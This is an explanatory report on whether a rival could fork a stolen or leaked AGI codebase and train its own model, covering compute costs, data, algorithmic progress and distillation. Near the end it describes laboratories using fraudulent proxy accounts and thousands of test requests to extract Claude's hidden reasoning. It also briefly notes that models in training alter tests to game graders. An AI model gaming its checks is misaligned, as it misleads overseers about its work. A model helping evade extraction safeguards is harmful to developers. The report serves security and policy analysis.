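# Could a rival fork a near-complete AGI codebase and train its own copy?

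## What a rival would be copying

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies are trying to build one, and each keeps a codebase of the source code, configuration files and documentation its staff use to build, train, test and run the system. The codebase does not include the trained model. Anyone who got hold of the codebase could fork it, which means making a separate copy to run and change without the original developer's consent or control. Whether a rival could turn that fork into its own working AGI depends largely on what the copy leaves out.

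In a code-only fork, a rival has the codebase but no trained model, so it must train its own. For example, an engineer might leave a leading laboratory with the full training repository on a portable drive. The drive holds the programs that prepare the training text and adjust the model, the settings for a run across many thousands of chips, and a few years of notes on what went wrong. The trained model is still on servers the engineer could not copy from. The engineer's new employer can read everything on the drive and start the training program, but it has no model that can answer questions.

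Something close to this has happened. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, then downloaded them to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning. The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software through which chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. This technology is used to train and serve models, but the secrets did not include a trained model. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

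Code also leaks by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). Developers had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The leaked code was the harness, the software around a model that lets it use other programs and sets limits on its behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called the leak "a free engineering education" for competitors, which seems fair. But anyone using a fork still needed a model to run in it.

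The worry is older than most of today's AI laboratories. Around 2010 it was about open-source AGI projects. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) acknowledged that terrorists might fork such a project, and added that a closed group could equally have a defector. The worry now applies to companies that keep their code secret.

### From code to a working model

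A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, which for a language model is mostly text. When training starts, the weights are random and the network's output is noise. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict the next fragment of a word (a token), measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The program itself need not change at all during training, because what the model learns from the data is stored in the weights.

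Developers call this first long run pre-training. They measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as often the stage that needs the most computation and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that training can continue from.

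Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act as an agent. The model learns partly by imitating worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The scores come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Post-training takes less computation than pre-training but a great deal of labour. Running the finished model is called inference, and it requires the weights and chips but no training data.

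The same code can produce a better or worse model depending on how long its owner pays to train it. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a codebase by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers the whole sequence, from training to a chat window, in about 8,000 lines. Anyone can download the code. Four hours of training on a rented machine with eight high-end chips, at roughly $24 an hour, produces a model that can just about hold a conversation. Twelve hours, or about $290, produces one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

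### What each artefact is worth by itself

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) is about what might replace open-source licence terms for AGI. Hatta lists the things that jointly determine a trained model and argues that reconstructing it requires all of them. A rival might try to get six of these.

| Artefact | What its holder can do | What its holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Code for preparing data, training, testing and running | Study the methods, start a training run, reuse single techniques elsewhere | Get any output from the original model |
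| Training data | Train a model of any design on it | Tell from the data alone how the developer trained on it |
| Weights | Run the model at once on sufficient hardware, and train it further | Rebuild it from scratch, or read off the whole method behind it |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and batch size) | Skip much of the trial and error in tuning a run | Rely on them for a different design or a different scale |
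| Software toolchain (frameworks, compilers, chip drivers) | Make the code run, and run fast | Produce a model without code and data |
| Hardware configuration (chip types, network layout) | Plan a similar cluster | Train anything until the chips are in place |

The departing engineer's drive contains the code, the hyperparameters, most of the toolchain, and a description of the hardware. A rival whose chips differ from the original developer's may have to rewrite part of the toolchain. The drive does not include the data, the weights, or the hardware itself.

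Users of some openly published projects are in much the same position. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a language model with 120 billion parameters, whose developers released their training code, configuration files and a stage-by-stage guide. A user repeating the training must supply the data, compute and storage. The developers also kept logs, checkpoints and session records, which document how the model was made "at a level finer than the code can express". Such records could save a thief a good deal of guesswork, but a copied repository may not contain them.

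Hatta's claim that no subset suffices holds for exact reconstruction, in which every weight is identical to the last bit. A rival does not need an exact copy, so it can use its own data in place of the missing data and accept a different model, as long as the result is good enough. This substitution carries some risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the choice and filtering of pre-training data greatly affect what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Still, Hatta's list is better read as a list of what a rival must replace than as proof that it cannot proceed.

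Code can also be valuable in ways that weights are not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares stolen weights with stolen algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights give a thief a usable model immediately, without any further research. Insights don't, but a thief can apply them to successive generations of models, which in some respects makes them worth more than any single model. Using a training recipe takes compute, data and engineers, though a thief without these could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped.

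### What "near-complete" can mean

A near-complete codebase may belong to a project that has no model yet, a partly trained one, or a finished one that the public has never seen. How much a rival would have to spend differs in each case.

If the code is finished but the model is untrained, nobody, including the original developer, knows whether the recipe works at full scale. A rival who copies the code would have to pay for the entire training run and might still get a disappointing model.

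Halfway through training, the code has worked for half a run, and the repository probably contains fixes that the staff made along the way. A rival with only the code must still start from random weights, while one who also takes the latest checkpoint only has to finish the run. The Swiss project Apertus, which publishes its code, weights and checkpoints, shows how large the difference can be. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of models trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the next version, the developers continued training those models, using about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one. Repeating the larger model's training from the code alone would therefore take about 17 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion when starting from the earlier weights. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens,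 so starting from the code alone would take about eight times as much compute.

Code that has already produced a trained model is more valuable to a rival, even if the model is unreleased and its weights stay secure. The rival gets a method that has been shown to work, perhaps with test results in the same repository, and can skip the experiments that failed. It would still have to pay to repeat the successful training run, unless the final weights also leaked, in which case it would pay only for inference.

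### How good the copy has to be

These costs are hard to judge without knowing what the copy is for. Useful capability is the level a copy must reach to serve its owner's purpose, which may be far below the original's.

A rival would need the least capability if it wanted the system for a single harmful task, such as finding software flaws for a break-in. Underground marketplaces already sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and the buyers of those tools do not need AGI. For a purpose like this, the rival might skip pre-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training and inference methods are relatively cheap to apply and could let small teams or individuals strengthen base models that anyone can download. A thief could therefore take the post-training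 code from a stolen codebase and use it on another developer's public weights. How much this would achieve depends on how much of the original's strength came from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which makes this shortcut more attractive than it was a few years earlier.

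A company that wants to take the original developer's customers needs a copy as good as the original. Public weights and a few borrowed techniques are unlikely to produce one, so the company would have to pay close to the full cost of development.

A rival could also aim for a copy that can speed up AI research. The copy could write training code and run experiments for the fork, which would start behind the original and improve from there. Laboratories already use their models this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's most capable systems drive its internal research, and states its aim of building an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was at the same time warning of new dangers from the acceleration and calling for mandatory safety rules.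 A copy would not need to surpass the original to speed up research. If the original is near AGI and already does research well, even a noticeably weaker copy might be capable enough.

### Obtain, train, run, steer

For a copied codebase to end in misuse, a rival must obtain it, train a model with it, run that model on enough hardware to matter, and steer it towards the rival's own purpose. If any of these fails, so does the misuse. The overall probability is a product:

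P(misuse) = P(obtain) × P(train, given obtain) × P(run, given train) × P(steer, given run)

If each of the four steps had even odds given success in the earlier ones, the chance of completing all four would be one in sixteen. These odds are only an illustration. A state that can break into a leading laboratory probably also has chips and engineers, so it is more likely to complete the later steps than a thief picked at random. Stealing finished weights would make the training step unnecessary and, with the other odds unchanged, raise the chance to one in eight.

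The condition most easily forgotten is that the rival must be able to steer its copy. It might train a capable model but be unable to make it reliably pursue a chosen purpose. Such a model could still do serious harm, but the harm would be accidental.

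## How much compute a copy needs

A rival that forks only the code has to pay for a training run before it has a model. Two formulas give a reasonable estimate of the cost. The first calculates the number of arithmetic operations from the size of the model and its training data, and the second converts those operations into chip time and money.

### From operations to dollars

The standard estimate of training compute is

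C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, N counts only the weights a token passes through.

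A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 83 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two counts are illustrative, but the total is realistic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest training run for which Epoch has a figure.

For the second formula, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, use

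cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Suppose a rival wants to repeat a run of Grok 4's size on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one chip does about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The run would take about 351 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost about $700 million. It would last 146 days on 100,000 chips, or four years on 10,000.

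| Run size (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 29 days | 293 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 351 million | $700 million | 146 days | 4 years |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.76 billion | $3.5 billion | 2 years | 20 years |

The last row is included because Grok 4 is no longer new, and a near-AGI system could well need more compute than it did. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run one year further along that trend would be about five times as large. Developers of the newest models have mostly not disclosed the size of their runs. The middle row is best read as what a completed run required.

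These sums depend heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the Chinese companies they studied. They chose a lower utilisation than usual because they assume those companies train on the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. With their ranges, the Grok 4-sized run costs from $600 million to $2.8 billion.

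Stolen code can also cut a rival's training costs by raising utilisation. A rival that reached 20% utilisation on its H100s would need twice as many chip-hours as one that reached 40%, and would pay an extra $700 million for the same model. Much of the difference comes from software that splits the work across thousands of chips and keeps them busy. Ding took software of this kind from Google. Such software is most useful to a rival with the same chips as the original developer, since different chips may need a different version.

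The first formula describes pre-training. Reinforcement learning costs more per useful operation because the model has to generate long attempts before the training program can score them, and chips run at low utilisation while generating text. Denain and Wu put utilisation in this stage at no more than about 20%. If half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half to pre-training at 40%, the total would rise to about 880 million chip-hours and $1.8 billion. A rival copying a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning would probably pay closer to that amount.

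### What stolen code saves

So far this section has counted the compute for one training run that works the first time. The original developer used much more, because it trained small models to compare methods, then larger ones to see whether the differences lasted, and discarded many of them. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that the large companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best recipes. It also cites Sholto Douglas, who researches reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying that developers do this because they want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive run.

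Grok 4 suggests that plentiful compute may not make up for weaker algorithms. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller contemporaries such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had. If they are right, a company with plenty of chips could gain more from a competitor's code than a company with few.

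Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development (R&D) went to experiments. They compared that spending with what the final training runs of the companies' released models would have cost.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
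| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the documents each filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They then looked up the training compute of the models each company released in a period starting one quarter later than the spending period, because a developer pays for a model some months before releasing it. They converted that compute to dollars with the cost formula above and ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws to estimate how uncertainty about utilisation, prices and missing data affected the result.

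MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes any research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from others, not its own hardware.

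If OpenAI's ratio held for a run costing $700 million, the original developer would have spent about $7.3 billion on R&D compute, and a rival that stole the finished recipe could skip up to $6.6 billion of it. A real fork would save less. The R&D total includes work on unreleased models, which the rival wouldn't need to repeat the current one anyway. It also includes generating synthetic data (training text written by other models), which the rival would have to redo if it didn't have the data. The rival's engineers would also need some test runs, if only to check that the code works on their cluster.

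There is some evidence on how much knowing what works reduces the compute needed for experiments. Companies behind the frontier already learn a lot from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, so they should use less of their compute for exploration and more for final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. But Z.ai used seven-eighths of its R&D compute for work other than final runs while it was following other companies, which suggests that general knowledge of what works does not remove the need to experiment. Working code is far more specific than a rumour, so it should reduce that need further.

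The best-known example of a misleading price for a final run comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the training cost at about $5.6 million, or 2.79 million H800 hours at $2 each. The reported hours are consistent with the formulas. The model sends each token through 37 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 35% of the chip's peak at ordinary 16-bit precision. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, but many readers took it for the full cost of building a leading model. The figure is also a rental price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though this overstates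 the cost of V3 because the servers could be used for many other models. For a company that had DeepSeek's code and data and could rent chips, $5.6 million would have been about the right computing budget.

### How the bill falls over time

A run of a given quality gets cheaper as researchers find methods that reach the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how fast this happened before 2024. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the same standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation relating a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data it saw:

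L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the parameters N and tokens D increase, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues added the year of publication, so that a newer model could be treated as if it had more parameters and data than it did. They estimated the pace of progress by finding the growth rate of these adjusted quantities that best fit the results. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 after one year and eight after two.

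That rate covers only pre-training and is an average over a decade. Later work has cast doubt on whether every developer achieved it.

Ho's estimate adds up to a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute each older version needed. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, a type of network common before 2017. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the inventions partly overlap. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs might add another factor of ten, which still leaves a several-hundredfold gap between the measured gains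 and Ho's estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing improvement when they varied the size of the training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat the LSTM by more and more as compute increased. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If that trend holds up to the size of a large 2023 run, the transformer's advantage there is about 350-fold. The other gain that grew with scale came from rebalancing model size and training text, after researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement the team could reconstruct, which totals about 3,400-fold over the period, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

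Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they projected the results to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, which are still tens of thousands of times smaller than Grok 4's. So I would not rely on the exact multiples, but the basic pattern is widely accepted. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

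A rival that can afford only small training runs gets much less from a stolen method than the original developer did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20. But methods that work well only at large scale are also hard to discover, because they look unremarkable or even harmful in small tests. The original developer had to pay for large experiments to learn which ones to keep. A rival that copies the code learns this without running those experiments, and with enough chips it can use all of the methods.

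Much of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data rather than better code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly documented training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to a little under a doubling each year, not far from the rate Gundlach and colleagues found. A rival that copied only the code would get the 3.7-fold gain from recipes but miss much of the 12-fold gain from data, unless it could assemble data of similar quality.

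Patel and Han warn against reading this as proof that model design hardly matters. Many design changes are meant to stop large runs from breaking down or to let a developer use far more chips at once, rather than to save compute, and a test with small models cannot detect those benefits. Careful data selection may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text. For both reasons, the code is more valuable to a rival planning a large run than the ratio of 12 to 3.7 implies.

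### OpenAI's loss curve

These estimates all end by 2025, and pre-training has since sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training results of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss L above. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities over every token in a test text. A lower number means better prediction.

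In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. They did the analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

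Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart does not show training compute, so a drop in loss could come from better methods, bigger runs or both. The data therefore cannot establish a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress, which would make stolen code go out of date much faster than before. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of research and a stock of unused compute took effect together. If so, the steep stretch is partly due to delayed gains and may not continue.

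*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also notes two problems with the measurement: the test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, which can shift the scores. More important for a rival, loss covers only part of training. It does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. By this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable in use. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A rival that copied only OpenAI's pre-training code in 2025 would have missed most of what made the product good.

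Other developers have also made pre-training more efficient. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a report by the language-model developer Magic, estimates a gain of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 over its predecessor, Kimi K2, and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark over Kimi K2. A rival could therefore reasonably plan on a roughly threefold gain each year, though that is on the optimistic side of the historical estimates.

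### What this does for a rival with 10,000 chips

A rival with 10,000 H100s would need four years to repeat the Grok 4-sized run if it started right away. The table shows how long the same result would take if the rival started later, with better methods and the same chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Start now | Start after one year | Start after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the copied code, unchanged) | 1,463 days | 1,463 days | 1,463 days |
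| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1,463 days | 697 days | 332 days |
| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1,463 days | 517 days | 183 days |
| 3 times | 1,463 days | 488 days | 163 days |

With a threefold yearly gain, the run would take about 490 days if it started a year later and 160 if it started two years later. A rival in this position would finish sooner by waiting a year than by starting at once.

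The top row matters just as much. A copied codebase contains the methods its developers had when it was copied, so the rival gets the yearly gain only if it keeps up with new methods by reading what others publish, doing its own research or stealing again. Published work may be enough for part of the gain. The rest will depend on how much the leading laboratories keep secret and whether the rival has engineers who can fit new techniques into a codebase they did not write.

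The historical rates may also not hold for a codebase that is already up to date. Gundlach and colleagues show that the pace of progress depends on the starting point. In one example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over transformers stays at a factor of two. A rival that starts with the best methods of 2026 already has the gains of the past decade, so further gains will have to come from new inventions.

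Instead of waiting, the rival could settle for a smaller run. In 146 days its 10,000 chips can do a tenth of the Grok 4-sized run, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, scales as compute raised to a power between about -0.09 and -0.15, depending on the study. Cutting compute to a tenth therefore raises the reducible loss by roughly 25% to 40%. No formula converts that increase into lost abilities. The smaller run might be enough for a rival that wants a competent programming assistant, but not for one that wants to match the original at research.

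### Who has enough chips

Very few organisations could carry out the run quickly, though it would be easy for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would do the same work as a given set of chips. The last column shows the result of the formula above if a developer used all its chips on this one run.

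| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Grok 4-sized run on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 15 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24 days |

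No developer would give its whole fleet to the run, since the same chips also serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference. But even a tenth of OpenAI's fleet would finish the run in under three months. The fleets are also growing quickly. OpenAI's grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Developers of this size could also afford the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about fourteen times the cost of the run.

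A rival outside this group could rent chips from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of their hardware. Renting 100,000 H100s for 146 days costs $700 million. Building a site of that capacity would cost about $5 billion, going by Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for a data centre in New Carlisle with the power of about 700,000 H100s. However, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so it would be hard to place an order of this size without one of them noticing.

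Smaller AI companies fall well short. MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget of $141 million would buy about 70 million chip-hours at $2 each, a fifth of what the run requires. Z.ai's $216 million would buy just under a third. Even with the full source code of Grok 4, neither company could have paid for a single training run of that size in 2025 without new investors.

States are better placed, though export controls on advanced chips slow some of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has at least as much capacity as New Carlisle, Horinger has the equivalent of at least roughly 50,000 H100s. At the same 40% utilisation, it could complete a Grok 4-sized run in about ten months.

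The number of groups able to train at a somewhat lower level is rising fast. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and on current trends there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and takes less than ten months on 10,000 chips. If a model trained with that much compute would be capable enough for a rival, getting the chips to train it is already a modest hurdle, though the rival would need more chips to run it afterwards.

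## Training data, feedback and unwritten know-how

A rival with the code and enough chips still needs training data. In a large project, the repository tends to hold only the data's address, such as a line in a configuration file naming a folder on the developer's storage servers. A stolen copy would include that line but not the data. The practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the human judgements used in post-training and the small models that score answers may also be stored elsewhere. The repository also won't contain know-how that the staff never wrote down.

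### Text, experts and practice environments

Text is the easiest of these to replace. Anyone can download FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face filtered from public web crawls and released in 2024. The first Apertus models trained on that much, but the illustrative Grok 4-sized run uses 83 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from the same amount of fresh text, so FineWeb could replace perhaps 60 trillion tokens.

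The filtering is harder to replace. Developers often train a small classifier to score web pages and keep only the best-scoring ones. The repository contains the program that applies the scores, but the classifier is a trained model and may be stored with the data instead. A poor substitute could waste a lot of compute, given how much of the gain in training efficiency Patel and Han traced to data. Still, a rival that can read the filtering code knows what the developer was selecting for, and training this kind of classifier takes little compute.

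Books and licensed archives are expensive for a company that obeys the law. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). A rival willing to steal a codebase might download books from the same libraries and pay nothing, unless it later wanted to sell its model in a country where it could be sued.

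Post-training also needs worked examples from experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. Developers buy many of these from contractors. Mercor, one of the larger contractors, said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, ten thousand examples that took five hours each would cost about $4 million. A rival could hire the same kind of experts, and if the stolen documentation included the developer's instructions to them, it would also know what to ask for.

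Those instructions can leak without any theft from the developer. Business Insider found in June 2025 that the contractor Scale AI kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. In March 2026 another contractor, Mercor, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor while investigating the breach. One contractor often serves several competing laboratories, so a single breach can expose how each laboratory defines a good answer.

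Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task and an automatic grader. A typical one is a copy of a software project with a bug, plus tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Good environments take a lot of work to build because a model in training will exploit any gap in the grader, for instance by altering the tests. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on human experts and environments, and that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI had spent five times as much on R&D compute in 2024.

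Some environments are ordinary software and may be in the stolen repository. For the rest, a rival could start from public collections. SWE-smith, a 2025 project, produced 50,000 programming tasks from 128 public code repositories by automatically breaking working code. Public tasks cover programming and mathematics much better than they cover work such as running a company's accounts, where automatic checks are harder to write.

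The last missing input is human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they would prefer. Meta collected more than 1.4 million such comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. A rival could pay people to make new comparisons or use another developer's finished model to make them. That model could also generate the worked examples and practice tasks.

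### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student takes on some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In the original method, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. As *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes, closed models do not expose those probabilities, so a rival must work from text alone. It sends the teacher a prompt x, receives an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and trains the student to reduce

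loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same next-token prediction as in pre-training, on different text. The existing training program can do it with hardly any changes.

The rival first needs access to the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories go through proxy services that resell it from large pools of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

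The laboratory then needs prompts that draw out the ability it wants. It can write these itself or use prompts from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Xiaomi saved conversations between its own MiMo models and their users, then replayed them to Claude to obtain better answers.

The rival also wants a reasoning model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, because the answers alone leave out much of what makes the model good. Anthropic hides or summarises this text. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Another laboratory later sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and Anthropic says the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

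Before training, the rival discards bad answers and cleans up the rest. Anthropic says Claude did some of this work too. By its account, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, ran 770,609 exchanges through a Claude-based cleaning step in ten days, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Claude thus acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning, replacing human feedback as well as human examples.

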